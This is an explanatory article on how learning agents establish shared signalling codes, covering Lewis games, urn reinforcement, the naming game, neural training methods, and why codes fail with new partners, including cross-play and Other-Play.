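# How learning agents establish a shared code, and whether it works with new partners and new tasks

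## Signalling games, shared codes and three kinds of transfer

Two agents need a code, or protocol, to communicate with symbols. The code consists of a mapping from meanings to symbols and the listener's way of interpreting those symbols. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Most speakers inherit their code, but research on emergent communication studies agents whose symbols start out meaningless, so the partners must agree on what each one means.

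Agents can establish a shared code slowly, over many practice games with one partner, or quickly, in an establishment phase at the start of an encounter. There, the partners link symbols to meanings before they have to rely on the code. The rest of the encounter is the use phase, when the code carries information the listener lacks.

The standard model comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). In 2016 and 2017, computer scientists began training pairs of neural networks from scratch on signalling games like Lewis's. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models, presents this history as its background. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 computer science publications on the subject, all but five from 2017 or later.

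### The Lewis game

*David Lewis on Convention* (Lepore and Stone) works through the usual illustration of a signalling game, the legend of Paul Revere, in detail. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether the British will attack by land or by sea. Revere has to place the defences, but he can see only the church tower, where the sexton hangs one lantern or two. The sexton is the sender, who observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. Revere is the receiver, who observes only the signal and chooses an act. Their interests coincide completely. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out a version in which each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 otherwise.

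With two states, two signals and two acts, each player has four possible strategies. If land and sea attacks are equally likely, the average payoff to each player is as follows.

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one lantern → land defence, two → sea defence | Revere: one lantern → sea defence, two → land defence | Revere: always land defence | Revere: always sea defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
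| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one lantern | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two lanterns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two cells with a 1 are the working codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and here a player who changes alone does strictly worse. The situation favors neither code, since both men could swap the meanings of the lanterns and communicate just as well. This is permutation symmetry, which means that relabelling all the symbols consistently gives another code that is just as good. The number of mutually incompatible codes grows rapidly as symbols are added.

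The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria, but no information passes in them. The sexton hangs the same lanterns whatever he knows, and Revere does the same thing whatever he sees. Revere gains nothing by attending to uninformative lanterns, and the sexton gains nothing by hanging informative ones for a man who ignores them. Game theorists call these pooling equilibria, and their payoffs can be high. In an example Skyrms gives in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, one state occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who always acts as if it had occurred averages 0.9 without any communication, so even a perfect code would add only 0.1. With three equally likely states, there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which one signal covers two of the states. Their average payoff is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for total pooling and 1 for a full code.

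The lanterns are an example of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and affect the outcome only through the listener's response. In Skyrms's analysis, if one of the two signals costs more than the prize of 1, both working codes stop being equilibria, because the sender does better by not using that signal.

Lewis's signalling game settles little about what a signal means. A single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or it could be an order to man the land defences. Lepore and Stone point out that the theory cannot distinguish the two, because in this game the state and the right act always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Lewis's idea of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, but his full definition also requires common knowledge: everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone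 else to, everyone knows this, and so on. Honeybees fit the game without meeting this requirement. Their dances direct other bees to nectar, and the match between dancers and watchers makes the dance informative whether or not a bee expects anything. Trained neural networks are probably closer to the bees in this respect, and the equilibrium analysis applies to them without any assumption about what they know of one another.

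### Neural agents and referential games

A neural agent is a program that makes choices using a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, change during training, and normally stay fixed afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the most common form of training in this field, the agent tries actions and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a cooperative game, both agents receive the same reward, and no one tells the sender which symbol to use for what.

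Many agents also have a short-term memory, a second set of numbers that the network rewrites at every step of the game as symbols and observations come in. An episode is one complete game between partners. When it ends, the short-term memory is erased but the parameters remain.

Researchers mostly pose Lewis's problem to neural agents as a referential game. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) defines a one-shot version in which each episode starts with a set of candidate objects, one of which is the target. The sender sees the target and composes a message of one or more symbols. The receiver sees the message and all the candidates, and must pick out the target from the others, called distractors. In some designs the sender also sees the distractors, so it can tell whether "dog" is enough to identify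 the target, as it is when the distractors are cars, or whether it must be more specific because they are dogs too. If the candidates in every episode are all the objects in the game, the referential game is the same as Lewis's game.

### How to tell whether agents communicate

A high score does not by itself show that a code exists, as the 90% case suggests. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished two signs of communication. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend statistically on what it observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the receiver acts differently because of the message. A sexton who hangs the right lanterns while Revere is asleep shows only positive signalling. If the sexton hangs lanterns at random and Revere acts on them, there is only positive listening.

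Lowe and colleagues produced the sleeping-Revere case in trained agents quite easily, though one would expect it to be rare, since a sender has no incentive to inform a partner who pays no attention. They had two agents exchange messages and then choose actions in a game whose payoffs changed at random every round. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, which looks like an announcement of intent. The researchers then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery, so the partner never received what the sender chose. The senders' original messages still predicted their actions about as well (mutual information 0.198, against 0.202 without scrambling, in the smallest games). Changing the message had practically no effect on the partner's choice in 89% of test games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

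The agent's messages correlated with its actions by accident, because the same layers of its network fed both choices. When each choice had its own network, the correlation nearly vanished. The partner could also already see the payoffs, which gave it about as much information as the message did.

The sender's behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of communication. A better test is to change the message, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the receiver's choice changes. Cutting off the channel altogether is a cruder test, because a network may perform worse on the unfamiliar blank input even if the messages never gave it any information. Comparing agents trained with and without a channel is not conclusive either, because the extra machinery of the channel may have helped the agents learn in some other way, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication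 in the Deep Learning Era*. Referential games mostly avoid this problem because the receiver has only the message to go on, so accuracy well above chance is good evidence both that the messages carry information and that the receiver uses it.

### Fixed codes and in-episode codes

If both signs are present, the next question is where the code is stored. Over years of parties, a couple may come to understand that a hand on the wristwatch means "let's go home". Neither has to explain the signal on the night, and nobody else in the room can read it. Their signal is a fixed code. A neural agent stores this kind of code in its parameters and uses it unchanged in every episode.

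Suppose two strangers without a common language carry a wardrobe down a staircase. On the first flight they can see each other, and one of them knocks on the wood once before stopping and twice before moving on. On the second flight the wardrobe blocks their view, but they can coordinate by the knocks alone. The knocks are an in-episode code: the partners made it during the encounter, hold it in short-term memory, and lose it when that memory fades.

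Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, formalised the distinction between fixed codes, which they call inter-episodic, and codes established within an episode, which they call intra-episodic. Their criterion for an in-episode code uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Early in the episode, the listener makes an observation and receives a symbol with it. Later, it receives the same symbol again. If the mutual information between the listener's memory and the earlier observation then rises, and both occurrences of the symbol caused the rise, the partners established that piece of code within the episode. If the listener responds to the symbol without such a precedent, the code is fixed. One way to test this is to change which symbol accompanies which object in the opening part of the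 game. A listener with an in-episode code will change its interpretation to match, while a listener with a fixed code will interpret the symbols as before.

Both kinds of agent depend partly on training. An agent that can build codes on the spot has that skill in its parameters, but it must create each code anew. Cope and Schoots found from the earlier literature that two agents simply trained together typically end up with a fixed code. This is unsurprising, since agents that always play together don't need to teach each other a code at the start.

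### Three tests that share a name

Researchers often report that a learned code "generalises", but the word covers at least three different achievements that are safer to keep apart: handling unseen inputs, working with unseen partners, and working in a different type of game. The survey by Peters and colleagues is typical in grouping unseen inputs and unseen partners as two forms of "zero-shot evaluation", and in treating a switch to a different type of game as a drastic case of unseen inputs.

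One kind of transfer is to **unseen inputs with the same partner**. Experimenters train a pair of agents while holding back some objects, typically new combinations of familiar features, and then have the pair communicate about them. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found that successful pairs did this almost perfectly if the space of possible inputs was large enough. But the result depends on how the unseen inputs differ from the training inputs. Samiei and colleagues trained agents on images with one object and tested them on images with two, and accuracy dropped.

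**Unseen partner, same task.** Here the inputs are familiar, but the agent had no contact with its partner in training. Succeeding with such a partner without further training is called zero-shot coordination, though agents may adapt within the episode. Researchers usually test it by comparing self-play, which pairs an agent with the partner or copy of itself that it trained with, and cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives an example in which two players must pick the same one of five cards without communicating. A pair in self-play can settle on the leftmost card and always match. If another pair has settled on the middle card, a player from the first pair will never match a player from the second. A large drop in performance from self-play to cross-play therefore indicates that agents rely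 on arbitrary conventions from training (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*).

The new partners in such experiments are usually copies of the same program, trained again from a different random starting point, which could make the test too easy. Wolski and colleagues checked this by also varying the details of the program, across eleven versions. Scores hardly changed (4.89 between agents from the same version, 4.85 between agents from different ones). This is reassuring, but it covers only one training method in one game.

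In transfer to a **new task**, the code stays the same but the listener has to use it for something else. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, compared codes from a referential game with codes from a reconstruction game, in which the listener has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the object from the message alone. They then trained new listeners on each code. The two codes worked equally well for picking out a target among held-out objects, but the referential code was clearly worse for rebuilding held-out objects.

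In that experiment, the code worked on unseen inputs but did poorly at a new task, because a sender that only has to distinguish a target from a distractor can leave out anything the choice doesn't depend on. As in the lantern problem, nobody can tell a description of the world from a hint about what to do while the task stays the same. The difference shows when a new task requires information the sender left out.

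Success with unseen inputs also doesn't show that a code will work with a new partner. Two pairs of agents could each have a systematic code in which the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape, but with the symbol A meaning red in one pair and blue in the other. Both pairs would name new colour–shape combinations without error. If they exchanged receivers, however, every message beginning with A would be misunderstood. A test on unseen inputs can't detect this mismatch, because relabelling the symbols doesn't change a pair's score.

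Being able to communicate with new partners also doesn't guarantee being able to communicate about new objects. Two agents that have memorised the same codebook of fifty objects will understand each other when they first meet, but neither will have a symbol for a fifty-first object.

Transfer to new tasks is easy to confuse with transfer to new partners because the standard test of a new task also introduces a new listener. Experimenters train that listener, often at length, on the old sender's messages, so its success shows that the messages contain the information the new task needs. The test doesn't measure whether a listener with no previous exposure to the messages could extract that information.

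## How two learners settle on a code through repeated play

Two players can arrive at a fixed code by playing the game many times and more often choosing whatever has worked before. They need no prior agreement and little intelligence. The simplest model of this process uses urns filled with balls, and its simplicity has let mathematicians prove what it leads to.

### Learning with urns

In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed the urn model for a game with two equally likely states. In the Paul Revere story, the sexton has one urn for land attacks and one for sea attacks, and each starts with one "one lantern" ball and one "two lanterns" ball. Revere has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one "land defence" ball and one "sea defence" ball. In each round the sexton draws a ball at random from the urn for the state he sees and hangs the number of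 lanterns named on it. Revere draws a ball at random from the urn for the signal he sees and takes the action named on it. Both men then put their balls back, and if the action was right, each adds another ball of the kind he drew. The chance of choosing an option is therefore proportional to its accumulated rewards, counting the starting ball as one. Economists call this rule Roth–Erev reinforcement.

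Four numbers are enough to describe all four urns, because the two men always add matching balls. If the sexton's land urn contains three "two lanterns" balls, Revere's two-lantern urn contains three "land defence" balls. The table shows one possible start to the game.

| Round | What happens | Land, one lantern | Land, two lanterns | Sea, one lantern | Sea, two lanterns | Chance of success in the next round |
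|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Land attack, two lanterns, land defence: success | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 2 | Sea attack, two lanterns, land defence: failure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 3 | Sea attack, one lantern, sea defence: success | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 4 | Land attack, two lanterns, land defence: success | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 59% |

The success in round 1 was luck. It hardly changed the overall chance of success, but it raised the chance for land attacks to 61% and lowered the chance for sea attacks to 42%, because Revere now tends to read two lanterns as land. That makes one lantern the better signal for a sea attack, and by round 4 the two men are drifting towards "two if by land, one if by sea", the reverse of the legend.

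Early accidents matter most because the first extra ball moved a probability from 1/2 to 2/3, while a ball added to an urn of a thousand moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The balls stay in the urns from one game to the next, as parameters do in a neural network, so the players build up a fixed code.

If the four counts in the table are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from left to right, the chance of success in the next round is

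1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

The difference *ad* − *bc* is zero when the sexton's signals don't depend on what he sees. The probability of success is then 1/2, and it can never be lower. Argiento and colleagues proved that this uninformative condition is unstable, because a small imbalance produced by chance tends to grow. They also ruled out the possibility that the players never settle on a code, or that one signal effectively drops out of use. They proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100%, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2.

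The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate typically ended above 99.9%, but in three runs it was still below 80%. Those three also eventually approached a full code.

### When learning stops at partial pooling

With more than two states, learning can get stuck permanently. Barrett ran the same simulation with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, again for a million rounds.

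| Number of states | Runs that failed to reach a full code | Success rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4% | mostly between 3/4 and 7/8 |

Barrett says that runs with a success rate below 80% count as failures, but his breakdown of the eight-state runs shows that the 59.4% counted as failures are those that ended below 87.5%. Every run did better than chance, and most of the failed eight-state runs still got at least three quarters of their rounds right.

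The failed runs ended in partial pooling, where one signal covers several states. Barrett reported the urn contents from a three-state example. In state A, the sender used signal 0 about 56% of the time and signal 2 the rest. In states B and C, it almost always used signal 1, which the receiver took to mean B 62% of the time and C 38% of the time. Using signal 2 only for state C would fix this, but the sender and receiver would have to change together. The sender's urn for C contained 126,805 balls for signal 1 and one for signal 2, and the receiver's urn for signal 2 contained 146,829 balls for act A and one for act C. If the sender tried signal 2 in state C, the receiver would almost certainly choose act A, and the sender would gain nothing.

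This trap cannot arise with only two states, because using both signals for one state would leave none for the other.

Some stuck runs recover with more play, but others can stay stuck permanently. In the four-state game, the failure rate fell from 32% after 10,000 rounds to 22% after a million, but in a smaller batch of 100 runs it was still 19% after 100 million. Argiento and colleagues had left open whether codes with both synonyms and shared signals could last. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that they can. The expected payoff rises on average as the players learn, but there is a positive probability that it levels off at such a code.

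A full code is even less likely to emerge when some states are more probable than others. When Barrett gave three states the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, 69 of 100 runs approached a full code. With 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 only 12 did, and with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 none did. Even with two states, a full code is no longer guaranteed if one state is more likely than the other. In simulations that Argiento and colleagues describe, the receiver sometimes ends up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the likelier state. People seem to have similar trouble. In the laboratory games in *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015), small groups quickly developed signal meanings, but clear meanings were less likely when there were more than two states or when the states were not equally probable.

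Small changes to the rules can make players much more likely to settle on a working code. In Barrett's runs with three states, adding one spare signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%. With four states, taking out a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%, because it weakened habits that worked only some of the time. Taking out two balls was too much punishment, and the share fell back to 76%. *The role of forgetting in the evolution and learning of language* reports a similar benefit from letting players forget old experience, because past partial success is then less likely to keep reinforcing a poor code.

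### The naming game

Urn players keep the same roles throughout, and the receiver never finds out what a misread signal was for. In the naming game, a whole population plays, players can switch roles, and the receiver can find out what a misread signal meant. According to *Diversity, competition, extinction (2010)*, the AI researcher Luc Steels first proposed the game for embodied agents that looked at objects, made up random names for them and passed the names on.

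Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), including Steels, reduced the game to a minimum in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Each agent starts with an empty list of words for an object. In each game, two randomly chosen agents meet as speaker and hearer. The speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has the word, both delete all their other words for that object. If not, the speaker points to the object and the hearer adds the word to its list. Suppose the speaker's list is *bado, kipu* and the hearer's is *kipu, tolu*. If the speaker picks *kipu*, both keep only *kipu*. If it picks *bado*, the hearer adds that word and has three.

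In a population of 1,000, the agents invent about 500 different words. The words then spread, the lists grow, and most games fail. As the lists begin to overlap, more games succeed, and each success deletes rivals of the winning word. A widespread word wins more often, so it spreads further, until it takes over quite suddenly. Baronchelli and colleagues proved that the population always ends up with one word. From any starting point, one agent has at least a small chance of meeting each of the others twice in a row and using the same word every time, which would wipe out all the alternatives. Given unlimited time, the population must eventually reach agreement by this or some other route.

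In their simulations, the number of games needed grew as the population size to the power 1.5, so a population 100 times as large needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. This assumes that any two agents can meet. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) reports that the exponent rises to 3 if the agents stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours. In networks with short paths between any two agents, as in human societies, it is about 1.4.

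Partial pooling can't arise in this game because, by assumption, no two agents invent the same word for different objects, and pointing establishes what each word refers to. The agents only have to eliminate synonyms, which is much easier than what the urn players have to do.

Neural agents can form a shared code in much the same way. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations in which a speaker used one of 100 symbols to single out a colour or photograph, and a listener tried to identify it. After a failure, the listener learned the right answer. It also trained itself to use the speaker's symbol when it became the speaker. No agent could access another's network. In groups of ten, any two agents used the same symbol for the same scene between 82% and 94% of the time, depending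 on the images. With 1,000 agents and one of the easier sets of images, they did so 92% of the time, and 96% of games succeeded.

The researchers then fixed the roles, so that half of the agents only spoke and half only listened. Between 83% and 98% of games still succeeded, but speakers used the same symbol for the same scene only 2% to 14% of the time. Each listener had learned the private code of every speaker. A population can therefore communicate well without a common code. When roles were not fixed, agents moved towards a common code mainly because they had to speak as well as listen. Adding imitation to the fixed-role version raised agreement only from 14% to 19% in the one set of images where the researchers tried it.

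### Reward alone, or gradients through the channel

Unlike Toquebiau and colleagues' listeners, most pairs of neural agents are not given the correct answer and learn only from a shared reward. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of training such agents.

In the first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent estimates the reward each possible message and action will bring. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, occasionally picks one at random, and corrects its estimates afterwards. This is trial and error, like the urns, but a neural network can handle far more complicated inputs.

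Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) uses gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each number in a calculation would affect the final error. During training, the sender passes the listener a real number instead of a symbol, so the two networks form one calculation. The training procedure can then trace the listener's error back through the message to the sender's parameters. A reward only measures how well the pair did, whereas the gradient also shows how the message should have been different.

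A discrete symbol can't change by a small amount, so gradients can't pass through it from the receiver to the sender. During training, DIAL instead has the sender produce a real number, then adds noise to it and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Values near the middle are easy to confuse under noise, so the sender learns to use the extremes. After training, a cut-off turns each message into a 0 or a 1.

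Gumbel-Softmax, another common technique, works with larger alphabets. The sender's network gives every symbol a score, the procedure adds random noise to each score, and a smooth function converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The listener receives a blend of symbols in these proportions. Gradients can pass through the blend because it varies smoothly with the scores. Lowering a setting called the temperature brings the blend closer to a single symbol.

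In one of Foerster and colleagues' tests, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn. In a riddle in which prisoners communicate through a single light switch, all the methods worked with three prisoners. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. The agents did best when they were all copies of one network, which makes it easier for them to learn the same code.

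DIAL works only if someone can train both agents together and pass information between their networks. Two agents with different owners could not normally learn this way, even though the finished agents exchange only symbols.

### Why each side waits for the other

Foerster and colleagues used a small game to show why it is so hard to settle on a code by trial and error. The sender sees one random bit and the listener sees another. The listener then picks one of two actions, and the right one depends equally on both bits. The pair gets +1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one.

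As long as the listener ignores the messages, every message brings an average reward of 0, whatever the sender has seen. The pair is then stuck in a pooling equilibrium, like the sexton and Revere, where neither gains by changing first. Eccles and colleagues (2019) called this a joint exploration problem and proposed giving agents extra incentives to send informative signals and to respond to the signals they receive.

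Urn players begin in the same position. They get out of it because a lucky round permanently changes the contents of their urns, and there are only four urns, all very small. Neural agents have vastly more strategies to search. In the riddle with four prisoners, Foerster and colleagues' formula gives 4 to the power 88,572 strategies for each agent. And when the listener misreads a useful message, the sender becomes less likely to send it again.

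Gradients help because, unlike the rewards, they don't average out to zero in the two-bit game. But the gradient includes the listener's sensitivity to the message as a factor, so it also vanishes if the listener has already learned to ignore the channel. A listener with random starting parameters usually has a little sensitivity, which training can build on.

### Failing to represent, find or keep a code

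Training can end without a working code for at least three reasons. The channel may be unable to represent a good code, the agents may never find one, or they may find one and lose it later in training. Chauhan and Bera tried to distinguish these causes in an experiment published in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (September 2026).

In their main task, two simulated robot arms grip the same bar and have three seconds to lift it and carry it to one of four targets. Only one arm's controller observes the target. The other also can't observe the bar or its partner's hand, but it receives one of four symbols (two bits) at every step. In the engineered condition, a script the researchers wrote sends a symbol that names the target's sector, and the receiver only has to learn to use it. In the learned conditions, the agents must develop the code themselves with the same four symbols. Each figure below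 is the average success rate over 25 training runs.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 0.494 |
| Code learned from scratch, gradients through the channel | 0.562 |
| Code learned from scratch, trial and error (RIAL) | 0.691 |
| Code learned after starting from an engineered solution | 0.857 |
| Engineered code | 0.936 |

The engineered code shows that two bits are enough for the task, but agents that learned from scratch with gradients did not do measurably better than agents without messages. Trial and error worked better than gradients here, the reverse of what Foerster and colleagues found in 2016, so passing gradients through the channel does not always solve the joint exploration problem.

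To find out what had gone wrong, Chauhan and Bera took the trained agents from the engineered condition and removed the script. The receiver already knew how to act on symbols, but the sender had never chosen one and had to learn how. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857, improving in 16 of the 25 paired runs, staying the same in seven and falling in two. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the channel can represent a good code and that the code survives further training. The agents that started from scratch had therefore failed to find one.

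Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The restarted agents inherited a trained listener, both arms' motor skills, and the part of the program that predicts future rewards. They also had twice the training, with 15 million steps added to the 15 million from the engineered condition. The gap of 0.295 therefore reflects all of these advantages together. Agents restarted from the no-message condition would have had the same extra training but no practised listener, which would have helped to separate these effects, but Chauhan and Bera report no such runs.

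Motor skills alone are unlikely to explain the failure, though. With the engineered code, the arms learned to carry the bar and use the symbols within the first 15 million steps, which was therefore enough training for everything except inventing the code. Chauhan and Bera did not test a longer run from scratch or a different family of training algorithms, so we don't know whether either would have led the agents to invent one.

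Agents can sometimes learn a code without a ready-made listener. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. Agents that learned a code from scratch succeeded 98% of the time, while agents without messages never succeeded. The bar task may be harder partly because the arms already succeed about half the time without a code. If so, it resembles Barrett's games with uneven states, where players who could do fairly well without a full code were less likely to develop one.

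## Why a code learned with one partner fails with another

Successful training produces one of many possible working codes. If two pairs each learn a perfect code and then swap receivers, how well the mixed pairs perform depends on how many codes were possible.

### Counting the codes

With *n* equally likely meanings and *n* symbols, a perfect code gives each meaning its own symbol. The first meaning can take any of the *n* symbols, the second any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, so there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible codes. If the training procedure doesn't favor any symbol over another, all *n*! codes are equally likely, and two separately trained pairs learn the same code with probability 1/*n*!.

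A mixed pair will still get some meanings right by luck. The receiver is equally likely to read the sender's symbol as any of the *n* meanings, so the average success rate is 1/*n*, the same as for blind guessing.

With five meanings and five symbols there are 120 codes. The chance that two pairs share one is 1 in 120, and a mixed pair is right 20% of the time on average. Individual pairs vary a good deal around that average:

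| Meanings the receiver reads correctly | Codes out of 120 | Share of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 45 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% |

Exactly four is impossible, because if four symbols match, only one is left for the fifth meaning.

Spare symbols don't change the average success rate. With three meanings and five symbols, each pair uses three symbols and never touches the other two. When a sender tries to convey "red" to a new receiver, there is a 1/5 chance that the receiver also uses that symbol for red, and a 2/5 chance that the receiver uses it for something else. In the remaining 2/5 of cases, the receiver never saw the symbol in training and guesses correctly 1/3 of the time. The total probability of success is 1/5 + (2/5)(1/3) = 1/3, which is again chance.

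Cope and Schoots ran a game of this size. They trained six agents, each with a copy of itself, and all six reached perfect scores with their copies. In 30 encounters between agents trained separately, accuracy averaged 0.39 (±0.32). If each listener always reads an unfamiliar symbol in the same arbitrary way, randomly chosen codes would average 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The counting argument therefore explains the low average and the wide variation. Each episode began with a chance for the sender to teach its code, but agents trained in the ordinary way had learned fixed codes.

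If some meanings are more common than others, trusting a stranger's signals can be worse than ignoring them. In Skyrms's example, where one of two states occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always assumes the more common state scores 0.9. A receiver who trusts a stranger's signals scores 1 if their codes match and 0 if they are opposite, for an average of 0.5 if the two cases are equally likely.

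The argument depends on the symbols being interchangeable, as they are in cheap talk. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses messages that require different amounts of energy, which gives agents a reason to prefer some to others.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

The gap between self-play and cross-play puts a number on this failure. Let *J*(*a*, *b*) be the average score when agent *a* takes the first role and agent *b* the second. For two trained pairs, A = (A₁, A₂) and B = (B₁, B₂), the self-play and cross-play scores are

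SP(A) = *J*(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ [*J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂)].

With *S* training runs, the averages are

mean SP = (1/*S*) Σᵢ SP(*i*)

mean XP = [1/(*S*(*S* − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ XP(*i*, *j*),

and the gap is mean SP − mean XP. For the five-symbol codes above, the expected values are 1 for self-play, 0.2 for cross-play and 0.8 for the gap.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a good sign only if the cross-play score is also high. Agents that guess at random have no gap, since they do equally badly with every partner.

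### Other-Play and the lever game

One response is to train agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

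A pair in self-play will settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1 and earn that reward every time. But another pair is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine, so players from different pairs match only 1/9 of the time and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever has a smaller reward, but it is the only one that does, so two strangers who both notice this can choose it and earn 0.9. Ordinary self-play would never settle on this lever, because a pair that trains together can earn more with any of the other nine.

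Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to the tenth lever. It starts from Φ, the set of relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs of the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. If π₁ and π₂ are the strategies of the two players, self-play looks for the pair that maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

𝔼 *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), with φ drawn at random from Φ.

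𝔼 is the average over relabellings, and φ(π₂) is the second player's strategy after relabelling. Choosing "lever 4" now earns 1/9 on average, because relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine levers with equal probability. Relabelling doesn't move the tenth lever, so choosing it earns 0.9. In practice, each agent sees every training episode through its own random relabelling.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to point out, for instance, all the blue cards in their partner's hand. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Agents trained by a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with new partners. With Other-Play added, they scored 23.93 and 15.32.

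Training self-play agents to predict which of their cards were playable also helped in this game. It raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without any relabelling, and to 22.07 when combined with Other-Play. The researchers suggest that the prediction task makes agents rely more on facts and less on private conventions.

Twenty members of a board game club then played with an Other-Play agent trained by the combined method and with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They did better with the Other-Play agent on 15 of 20 decks, worse on three, and equally well on two. The sample is small, but the improvement extended to human partners, who had not been trained by any method.

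The original argument that Other-Play is the best possible method assumed that each game has only one best strategy under the Other-Play objective. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that a game can have several mutually incompatible best strategies, as in a two-stage version of the lever game.

### Why free messages become useless

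In a one-shot game of cheap talk, Other-Play does not give strangers a code. Suppose a sender has five symbols for five meanings. The random relabelling turns whatever it sends into one of the five symbols with equal probability, so

P(symbol received | meaning) = 1/5 for every symbol and every meaning.

The message is statistically independent of what the sender saw, so the receiver can do no better than guess the most common meaning. If all five meanings are equally common, it is right 20% of the time. Nothing the sender does can change that score, so training does not favor one way of signaling over another, and the pair stays in a pooling equilibrium.

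Strangers with perfect but unrelated codes also average 20%, so Other-Play gives up a perfect self-play score without improving cross-play. It does help when some meanings are more likely than others. In the 90% example, agents that have learned to ignore the channel score 0.9 with a stranger instead of 0.5.

A better optimiser wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the game itself. If two agents have never met, all symbols are free and interchangeable, and there is only one message, neither agent knows anything that can single out one code. An establishment phase gives them a way to settle on one. Channel permutation, which Cope and Schoots describe as a form of Other-Play, makes use of this phase.

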